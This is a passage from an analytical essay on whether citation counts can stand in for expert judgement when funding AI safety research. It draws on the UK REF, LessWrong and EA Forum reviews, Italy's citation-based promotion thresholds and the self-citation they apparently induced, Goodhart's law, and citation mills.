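This literature also contains much higher correlations, some above 0.9, but they mostly come from comparing totals. Suppose one university submits 1,000 papers, of which 20% get four stars and 40% are highly cited. Another submits 50, of which 40% get four stars and 20% are highly cited. The shares rank the two universities in opposite orders. But the larger one has 200 four-star papers against 20 and 400 highly cited papers against 10, so the totals rank them in the same order. Traag and Waltman simulated universities whose grades and citations were unrelated, and the totals still had a correlation of 0.7 to 0.8 because some universities were bigger. In the real data for mathematics, the correlation was 0.96 for totals and 0.39 for shares.

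This matters for AI safety because comparisons between organisations in the field often use totals. A company with 500 researchers will beat an institute with ten on total citations and almost any other measure that grows with size.

Traag and Waltman therefore prefer to measure how much a university's result would change if counts replaced panels. In physics, the median change in the share of four-star papers was almost 3 percentage points. (They compare this with an overall four-star share of about 30%, but their own counts of outputs imply about 22%.) To estimate the effect on funding, they use the median percentage change in the number of four-star papers, which was 12% in physics, almost 15% in clinical medicine and about 16% in public health. In biology it was 32%, even though the totals had a correlation of 0.98, so a department could lose about a third of this funding despite the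 high correlation.

The median also doesn't show the extreme cases. Grading by citations would have given Oxford's physicists 22% fewer four-star papers than the panel did, and Aberystwyth's 255% more.

### Would the same panel give the same grades twice?

Whether a 12% change is large depends on how much the results would change if different experts repeated the grading. Nobody had measured that for the REF, so Traag and Waltman simulated it by adding random error to the grades and repeating the exercise 1,000 times, once with small errors and once with large ones. In many fields, a typical university's number of four-star papers moved by 10% to 15% between simulated panels. In physics, replacing the panel with citation counts would therefore have changed the results about as much as replacing it with another panel. The same was nearly true in clinical medicine and public health, but not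 in most fields. This conclusion depends on the size of the errors, which they had to assume.

Italy's national assessment, the VQR, had reviewers and a citation-based formula score a sample of the same articles. Bertocchi and colleagues (2015) studied 590 of these articles in economics, management and statistics and found fair to good agreement between reviewers and formula. Baccini and colleagues later analysed the Italian data and found that in science and engineering the agreement on single articles was weak at best. Traag and two Italian colleagues then compared institutions, and found that in some fields the formula agreed with a reviewer about as well as two reviewers agreed with each other. That supports the British simulation, but it is a weak test if reviewers often differ, and Traag and Waltman cite the 2015 paper as evidence that they disagree a good deal.

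Disagreement between reviewers also lowers the correlations for single papers. If the errors in the grades are random, the correlation that we observe is

observed correlation = correlation with error-free grades × √reliability

where reliability is the correlation between two independent gradings of the same papers. Suppose that reliability in computer science were 0.5. The observed 0.48 would then imply a correlation of 0.68 between citations and the grades that a panel without random errors would give. Some of the apparent failure of citation counts may therefore be noise in the panels.

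However, some errors are not random, and the formula then makes the counts look more accurate than they are. Panels in some fields were given citation data, and other panel members could look the numbers up. If they did, the agreement partly reflects the influence of the counts on the grades. Panels can also favour particular kinds of work. Dix's *Citations and Sub-Area Bias in the UK Research Assessment Process* compared citations and grades in computer science and found signs of a hidden bias between sub-areas, which may have favoured some universities. HEFCE found that women in computer science were less likely to get four stars than men whose papers had the same scores on the indicators. Either the panel undervalued the women's papers or the indicators overvalued them, and the data can't show which. Traag and Waltman make the same point about the whole exercise, that nobody can say whether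 counts or panels are closer to the truth without a third measure of quality.

They also don't recommend replacing the panels, partly because of the risk of a Goodhart effect. Italy's promotion rules are a test of that effect.

### Programs as reviewers

Mike Thelwall's group, which made the 2022 comparison of citations with expert ratings, also trained programs to predict the panels' grades, using about 85,000 articles from the 2021 assessment. The programs' inputs were citations, details of the authors and journal, and words from the abstract. In the field where they were most accurate, they gave the same grade as the panel for 72% of articles. In much of engineering, the social sciences and the humanities, they did little better than always guessing the most common grade.

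Thelwall later asked ChatGPT to grade 51 of his own articles by the REF's published criteria and compared its grades with his own. Single runs had an average correlation of about 0.28 with his grades, but averaging the grades from 15 runs raised the correlation to 0.51. Averaging removed some of the model's randomness, as it does with human reviewers. The test was small, the only human grades were Thelwall's grades of his own work, and ChatGPT could have been responding to how well an abstract was written.

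For now, the UK's research assessment still relies on expert judgement. REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025), which became final in November 2026, calls the exercise "a process of expert review". Panels in 34 fields will judge submissions during 2029, and the results will guide around £2 billion of funding a year. The rules on outputs include a section on citation data, but the panels award the grades. Outputs count for 55% of the result, down from 65% in 2014. Case studies of the research's effects outside universities count for 25%, and the research environment for 20%. Software, datasets and policy analyses are eligible as outputs, according to a January version of the rules from REF 2029 (2025), so a tool such as Inspect could be graded on its merits even if nobody cited it.

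REF 2029 (2026) announced that all four main panels, which supervise the fields, have agreed on shared definitions of quality for the first time. In 2014 the fields seem to have used different standards. Mathematicians awarded 1.18 four-star grades for every paper among the most cited 10%, while clinical medicine panels awarded 0.57. Shared definitions may not close a gap of that size.

The case studies come closest to what an AI safety funder wants to know, because a university has to show that someone used its research and that something changed. But universities can exaggerate more easily in written accounts than in counts. Times Higher Education's *Fears over 'polishing' of REF statements spark audit calls* reports this concern about the statements on research environment, which universities could embellish or polish with AI. One professor said that a purely metrics-based exercise would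 leave "little opportunity for stretching the truth". A panel member from the pilot thought an auditor would rarely be able to prove misrepresentation.

### Good research and lower risk

Even if citations matched expert grades perfectly, a funder who wants to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe could not rely on them alone, because panels grade originality, significance and rigour, not risk reduction. A panel could reasonably give four stars to a training method that also sped up the race between companies, and two stars to a dull replication that stopped a developer from relying on a broken safety test.

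If citations are connected to risk reduction only through quality, the correlations multiply:

citations with risk reduction = citations with quality × quality with risk reduction

The correlation between citations and expert judgement is 0.48 in computer science. If the correlation between expert judgement and risk reduction is 0.5, which is a generous guess, multiplying the two gives 0.24, so citations would account for about 6% of the variation in risk reduction. If the second correlation is 0.2, they would account for less than 1%. Side effects on AI capabilities could weaken the connection further.

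Averaging over institutions doesn't solve this, because an institute may do excellent work on topics irrelevant to catastrophe. Experts could in principle grade research's effect on risk directly, but the REF does not ask them to.

### What forums do with hindsight

The closest thing AI safety has to a regular assessment is the Annual Review on the forum LessWrong. According to LessWrong, the review covers posts that are one to two years old, so that the initial excitement has faded and flaws have had time to appear. Posts with at least two preliminary votes move on to a month of discussion, and those that receive at least one written review reach the final vote.

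The final vote is quadratic, so each further vote for the same post takes more points than the last. In the textbook version, n votes take n² points. Someone with 100 points could give 10 votes to one post or two votes each to 25 posts. This lets people show how strongly they feel, but giving many votes to a favourite uses up their points quickly.

In the review of posts from 2019, 88 people voted. Experienced users ranked two essays on AI risk highest, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* and *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which discusses AI systems that develop their own goals during training. In both of the first two years, the organisers saw little correlation between the review results and the posts' karma, the running total of ordinary votes. They took this as a sign that the review was worth the effort, because if the two had matched, they could have just sorted the posts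 by karma.

That is a reasonable inference, but there are other explanations. Only 116 posts were included, and all had already been nominated, so most were probably popular. A correlation is weaker within a group that has already passed a similar test, just as height is a poor predictor of skill among professional basketball players. With so few voters, some of the difference must also be due to chance.

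The voters' expertise varied, and so did what they were voting on. A review of a book on human cultural evolution tied for fourth place, so "most valuable" did not mean "reduced the risk of catastrophe". Experts also disagreed. One commenter called *Thoughts on Human Models* one of the five or so most important posts of the previous five years for people working on AI safety, but it finished about 76th. Another went through its arguments and found most of them unconvincing or minor. The first commenter hadn't written a review, partly for lack of time and partly because he worked with one of the authors. A panel with assigned readers would at least have ensured that someone argued for the post before the vote.

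In the Effective Altruism Forum's Decade Review, users could score older posts from −9 to +9. The post *Karma Police* compares the results with karma, adjusted because older posts had fewer readers to vote for them. The correlation was 0.47, similar to the figure for citations and grades in computer science.

The 0.47 is a rough figure, calculated from the top 150 posts in the Review and the top 371 by karma. More than half of the Review's posts were not on the karma list, and each of these was given an arbitrary rank of 1,000, so a different placeholder would give a different correlation. The post describes its analysis as mediocre and possibly wrong, and notes that influential work such as the book *The Precipice* was missing from the Review. The same community also cast both sets of votes, so anything its members commonly overrate would do well in both.

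Someone who had read the forum's 371 most upvoted posts would still have missed most of the 150 that its users valued in hindsight. *Karma Police* suggests asking people to bet on which posts the next review will favour, and LessWrong has been experimenting with such markets. A market could give a funder an estimate of expert opinion a year or two earlier. But it would be predicting how people will vote, so a post that voters overrate would still have a high price.

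### Who can judge relevance to catastrophe

In 2026 a project that tracks AI safety papers had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. The model identified 2,328 as AI safety papers, sorted them by topic and scored how central safety was to each. The team also considered scoring relevance to existential risk but decided against it, because they had found that language models judge this poorly and that even people's judgements sometimes contradict each other.

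They gave no figures for either observation, so it is unclear how bad the models were or how often people disagreed. But both observations are plausible. A model can match an abstract to a list of topics, but relevance to catastrophe depends on how AI will develop, which method companies will adopt, and what would have happened otherwise. Two experts who agree about everything in a paper can still give it opposite scores because one expects catastrophe to come from misuse and the other from systems that deceive their overseers. Averaging 15 runs of a language model helps when the runs scatter around a good answer, but it doesn't correct an error that the runs share.

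The British exercise and the forum reviews suggest a way to test whether experts can judge a paper's effect on AI risk. A funder could draw a random sample of perhaps 200 safety papers and give each one to several readers working independently. The readers would score quality and effect on risk separately, with negative scores on the second scale for papers that increase risk. The funder should calculate how well the readers agree before comparing their scores with any count.

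More readers would help if the agreement between them is weak but real. If two readers' scores have a correlation of 0.2, the average of k readers has a reliability of 0.2k / (1 + 0.2(k − 1)), which is 0.43 for three readers and 0.71 for ten. The cost would be modest. The 2014 panels' time cost about £100 per output, including the time spent judging case studies and research environments. At ten times that price, ten readers for each of 200 papers would cost about £200,000. If the readers' scores for risk had a correlation near zero, no number of readers would produce a usable ranking, and the funder would learn that expert opinion can't settle the question either.

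## Italy's promotion rules: what happens when citations become the target

British panels can look up a paper's citations, but they award the grade themselves. In Italy, from 2012, scientists had to pass numerical thresholds before a committee would consider them for associate or full professor, and two of the three measures depended on citations. These rules unintentionally created a large test of the Goodhart effect.

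### Better than half the professors

A 2010 law required candidates to earn a national qualification before they could apply for a professorship at any Italian university. In the sciences, medicine and engineering, the national evaluation agency compared candidates' journal articles, citations and h-index with those of people who already held the job they wanted. The first thresholds were medians, so a candidate for full professor had to beat half of existing full professors on at least two of the three measures. A committee of five then made the decision. The first round attracted 59,148 applications across all subjects.

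The agency included self-citations in the counts. A scientist with eleven papers cited ten times each has an h-index of 10. If she publishes a twelfth paper that cites the other eleven, she gains one article and eleven citations, and her h-index rises to 11. Italy used a version of the h-index that favours recent papers, but self-citation can raise it in the same way. The agency also recalculated the thresholds for each round, so if enough scientists did this, the thresholds would rise for those who didn't.

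### How often a country cites itself

Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for the effect in national totals. They defined a country's inwardness as

I = 100 × S / C

where C is the number of citations to the country's papers and S is the number that come from papers with at least one author in the same country. The measure rises if authors cite themselves more. It also rises if colleagues form a citation club and trade citations, which a check on each author's self-citations would miss. Some inwardness is normal, and big countries have more of it because they have more papers of their own to cite. The test is therefore whether Italy's inwardness rose faster than that of similar countries.

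The comparison countries were the other ten members of the G10, which has eleven in total. The table shows the rise in percentage points for Italy and four of these countries, and the last row is the average for all ten. I is the inwardness of papers published in a given year.

| Country | 2000 to 2008 | 2008 to 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.82 | 8.29 |
| Germany | 1.69 | 5.47 |
| United Kingdom | 1.45 | 4.40 |
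| United States | 0.14 | 2.87 |
| France | 1.57 | 2.68 |
| Average without Italy | 1.18 | 3.55 |

Italy rose from 20.6% in 2000, when it ranked sixth in the group, to 30.7% in 2016, when it ranked second. In the later period, its rise was the largest of the eleven countries in 23 of 27 fields.

Italy's curve bends upwards around 2010, but the government published the criteria only in June 2012. Baccini and colleagues point out that the measure assigns each citation to the year of the cited paper. A scientist who began padding her reference lists with her own papers in 2013 would mostly have cited those from the preceding few years, which raises the figures for 2010 to 2012. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the national curve can't date the change precisely.

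### Other explanations for the rise

International collaboration can raise inwardness without any gaming. If Italian and French scientists write a paper together and a French team later cites it, the citation counts as a self-citation for both countries. But Italy collaborated less than most of the group, and its collaboration rate showed no unusual jump. Specialisation could also explain the rise, since people who work on narrow topics have fewer colleagues to cite. Baccini and colleagues had no data on specialisation, but they thought it implausible that scientists in most fields would have narrowed their interests at the same time, and only in Italy.

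After rejecting these explanations, they concluded that strategic citing was the most likely one. Because they reached this conclusion by elimination, it is weaker if they missed an alternative. Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021) suggest another explanation in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*. Authors who know their citations will be counted may take more care to credit their own relevant work. In that case nobody would have cheated, but the counts would still no longer mean what they did before.

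Abramo and colleagues also object that inwardness covers many people whom the thresholds didn't affect, such as company researchers and humanities scholars. The results by field strengthen this objection. Arts and humanities and the social sciences are among the 23 fields in which Italy's rise was the largest, yet the qualification mostly didn't use citations there. Baccini and colleagues warn that their database covers Italian work in these fields poorly. Either poor coverage distorted those results, or something besides the thresholds was raising inwardness.

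*A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019* (Baccini and Petrovich, 2023) identified a flaw in the 2019 study, which counted 17 years of citations for papers from 2000 but only one year for papers from 2016. Self-citations tend to arrive sooner than other citations, so the shorter periods inflated the recent figures for every country. When Baccini and Petrovich counted citations over the same number of years for every paper, self-citation rates fell over time in most of the 50 countries they studied. The sizes in the table are therefore unreliable, but Italy still diverged from the rest of the G10 from 2010 and was the only member with an anomalous trend.

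### Fifteen thousand professors

Abramo and colleagues instead followed 15,037 individual professors in the fields with citation thresholds. They counted a self-citation only if an author cited a paper he or she had helped write, and assigned it to the year of the citing paper, which avoids the dating problem. Self-citations per publication rose from 1.74 in 2008–2012 to 2.00 in 2013–2017. Some of that increase would be expected anyway, because people with more past papers have more to cite. After the team adjusted for this and for co-authors, breadth of topics and other factors, the increase was 9.5%, with a visible jump in 2013.

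Self-citation rose most among academics with a strong incentive to increase it. Assistant and associate professors who had not qualified in the first round increased their self-citation rate by 15.0%, compared with 3.3% for associate professors who had already qualified for the top rank and had nothing left to gain. But full professors' rate rose by 9.9%, even though they had no further promotion to seek. Some may have wanted to sit on the committees, whose members also had to pass thresholds, and others may have co-written papers with juniors seeking promotion. The group that had not qualified also started with the lowest rate, so part of its rise could be catching up.

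Few people cheated flagrantly. Among the 14,259 professors whose self-citation rates the team could compare before and after, 41.1% showed no increase, and only 22 had an extreme one. A 9.5% increase on a base of 1.74 self-citations per paper is about 0.17 more per paper, so someone who writes ten papers a year gains fewer than two citations. But self-citations also draw attention to a paper, and Abramo and colleagues cite an estimate that each one brings about three citations from other people within five years. This is enough to help a candidate just below a median, but far too little to notice in an individual record.

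Neither study is conclusive alone. Baccini and colleagues had comparison countries but couldn't adjust for what individual researchers were doing, while Abramo and colleagues could make that adjustment but had no comparison country. Together, the studies make it likely that the thresholds changed how Italian researchers cite.

Similar changes may have happened elsewhere. Baccini and Petrovich found anomalous trends in twelve of their 50 countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Russia and Colombia, and all twelve had introduced rewards for publications or citations. They examined the policies of those twelve far more closely than those of the other 38, which makes the match less convincing. More usefully, they observe that Belgium, Croatia and Sweden use citations to evaluate universities but don't show the anomaly. They infer that people respond to citation counts that affect their own salary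 or promotion, and much less to counts used in a formula for the whole university.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Citing oneself to win a promotion is one way a measure can fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect more broadly, as any case in which optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the measure used to track it, and distinguishes four kinds. The examples from research assessment below do not come from the paper.

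A regressional effect can occur without anyone reacting to the measure. If a measure equals the goal plus some noise, picking the highest scores also selects for noise. In the invented example at the start, papers with 77 times the median citations had a median effect only 3.4 times the typical one, so a funder who picked them for their citations would be disappointed even though nobody had gamed anything. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone. The remedy is to expect less from a high score, in this case 3.4 times the typical effect rather than 77.

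That remedy assumes that a higher count still means a better paper on average, and whether it does depends on the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple model and finds only a weak effect when the noise is normally distributed. If the noise has a power-law tail heavier than the goal's, the relationship reverses among the highest scores, where higher scores go with worse results. Suppose quality can bring a paper up to about 300 citations, and hype can bring it 10,000. Papers with slightly more than 300 citations include some of the best, but a paper with 5,000 got there through hype and is probably of ordinary quality. The invented example left out this possibility because it assumed bell curves on a logarithmic scale.

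An extremal effect occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down beyond it. For example, a funder might find that among papers with 5 to 100 citations, the more cited ones are usually better, and then look for papers with 5,000. Many of those would be surveys, datasets and standard tools, which people cite for convenience, and the funder never tested the pattern on them.

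In a causal effect, the assessor's own intervention breaks the link. Suppose that careful teams both write sounder papers and publish their code. A funder notices that code and soundness go together and requires code from every grantee. All the teams now publish code, careless ones included, so it no longer tells the funder which papers are sound. (The rule may still be worth having, because other people can use the code.)

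Italy is a clear example of an adversarial effect, which comes from people pursuing their own goals. Its promotion rules rewarded citations, and some scientists began citing themselves more. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a similar, possibly untrue story about colonial India, where the authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

### Citations for sale

Self-citation is limited by how many papers an author has written. Authors who want more citations can invent or buy them. *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* (2012) reports an experiment in which researchers created a non-existent researcher and used fake documents to add citations to their own profiles. Google Scholar accepted the documents because it counted citations from every kind of document.

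Twelve years later, *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024) reported that the site still indexed any document it came across online, and demonstrated this with another fictional profile. The paper also documents what it calls citation mills, which sell citations to researchers. Methods for catching self-citation and citation cartels look for suspicious patterns in who cites whom. But a buyer may have no connection with the researchers whose papers supply the citations, so nobody can tell with certainty from these patterns that a particular citation was bought, or say how many were. The number of fake GitHub stars is easier to estimate, because the accounts that give them behave alike.

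Language models make fake papers easier to produce, since they can write a plausible one with a long reference list in minutes. They also sometimes invent the references. A reference to a paper that doesn't exist doesn't raise any real paper's citation count, so it misleads readers more than it distorts rankings. But a machine-written paper with genuine references adds a citation to every paper it cites, whether or not anyone meant to cheat.

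Google Scholar covers AI safety preprints better than its rivals do because it is less selective, which also makes it easier to manipulate. Stricter databases do not fully solve this problem. The Italian agency took its counts from Scopus and Web of Science, and people still cited themselves.

### What AI safety organisations report

No AI safety funder appears to have published a rule tying grants to citations, or a statement that it discounts them. Training programmes are more open about what they count. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* is an advertisement for MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. It says that 446 fellows have written more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations, and that the organisation has an h-index of 37. It also says that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups.

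These figures come to about 49 citations per paper, well above the 28 that ETO found for the average safety article, although the two numbers may come from different databases. An organisation's h-index is less informative, because it grows with the number of papers and can't fall unless the database removes citations. The advertisement shows what MATS reports to applicants, not how it chooses fellows or what it rewards them for, though a fellow could reasonably infer that citations will be welcome.

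MATS has also asked its alumni about its counterfactual effect. According to *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 8% said the programme had made their publication "much higher" in quality, and one wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without it. These answers are closer to what a funder wants to know than an h-index is, but they come from people with reason to be grateful. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis of 106 survey responses, argues that who chooses to respond biases the survey upward, and suggests treating the results as an upper bound. Respondents credited professional connections and a stronger CV more often than new skills. The analysis still recommends using the survey alongside publications and mentors' evaluations, which it does not discount in the same way.

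There is no direct public evidence that AI safety researchers game citations. Fake-star campaigns have involved AI repositories, but nobody has shown that a safety project ran one. There is also no direct testimony from researchers about how such counts affect their own choice of topic. The impression that most safety papers aim at citations from academics came from someone who had collected thousands of papers, and Richard Ngo's complaint that people choose prestigious work was about his colleagues' motives rather than his own.

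Baccini and colleagues cite studies from other fields in which researchers judged by indicators avoid innovative and interdisciplinary topics, and neglect teaching because it isn't rewarded. They add that, until recently, most of the evidence was anecdotal. In AI safety, the same pressure would presumably favour highly cited benchmarks over theory posts on forums.

Someone could test for citation gaming by calculating inwardness for organisations instead of countries. If a funder announced that it would consider citations, they could check whether the share of each grantee's citations that came from its own staff and close collaborators then rose faster than at similar groups without grants. A high share alone would be weak evidence of gaming, because researchers in a small field often know each other.

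### Remedies

Italy followed the usual advice to use several indicators, but its three didn't help prevent gaming because one self-citing paper can raise all of them. Additional indicators protect against gaming only if raising them takes different actions that each require substantial effort. Citations and bug reports from outside users would be a better pair than citations and an h-index. Excluding self-citations is an easy improvement, but it doesn't stop researchers from buying citations or agreeing to cite each other.

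Random audits work best against clear offences. Suppose a padded record is worth €20,000 to a candidate and assessors check one candidate in 20. Even if every check catches the cheat, the penalty must be about €400,000 (20,000 / 0.05) to remove the temptation. A long ban from promotion might cost a candidate that much, but no committee could impose one for a self-citation that might be legitimate. Assessors can punish forged papers and invented references, which they can prove are false.

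A different kind of audit checks whether a paper's citations come from people who used the work. An assessor could draw 20 of the citations at random and read the passages around them. If none of the 20 comes from someone who used the work, very probably fewer than 14% of all the paper's citations do. This takes a few hours per paper, so it suits a shortlist. It also makes padding less rewarding, because anyone who reads a padded citation can see that it is empty.

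A funder could also pay for results after the fact. Hindsight makes results easier to judge, but it took most of a decade before anyone could see much of the reward hacking papers' effect, and few researchers can work that long without money. If the funder judges the results by citations, researchers still have a reason to pursue citations. Rewards that can't go below zero also encourage gambling. Suppose a project has an equal chance of averting 100 microdooms and of causing 150. On average it adds 25 microdooms. A funder that pays $1,000 for each microdoom averted, and charges nothing for harm, would still pay the researchers $50,000 on average.

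Assessors who read the work are the strongest protection, but it matters when they read it. Italy had expert committees, but thresholds removed candidates before the committees saw them, and the same kind of threshold decided who could serve. Baccini and colleagues fear that any system combining expert judgment with indicators can end up being decided by the indicators. A funder can reduce this danger by having people read the work without seeing the counts, then using the counts to find work the readers may have missed. It can also avoid using counts in decisions about individuals. The British data suggested that citations agree with experts better for whole universities than for single papers, and the evidence from Belgium, Croatia and Sweden suggests that people also game citations less at that level.

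Italy's parliament gave final approval to abolishing the national qualification in July 2026, according to Avvenire's *Università, la riforma del reclutamento è legge* (2026). The reported reasons were mainly lawsuits, inconsistent criteria and a surplus of candidates, not citation gaming. More than 71,000 people had qualified since 2012, but universities had appointed fewer than 40,000. Committees drawn mostly by lot will instead choose among candidates, who must also give a trial lesson.

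The process still uses numbers. According to Panorama's *Riforma università*, candidates will certify online that they meet productivity requirements for their subject, which a ministerial decree is to set. In La Tecnica della Scuola's *Riforma del reclutamento universitario, la Camera dà il via libera*, the head of a teachers' union complains that these requirements extend the logic of "publish or perish". If the decree leaves out citations and Italy's self-citation rate then falls back towards its neighbours' rates, the case that the thresholds raised it will be much stronger.
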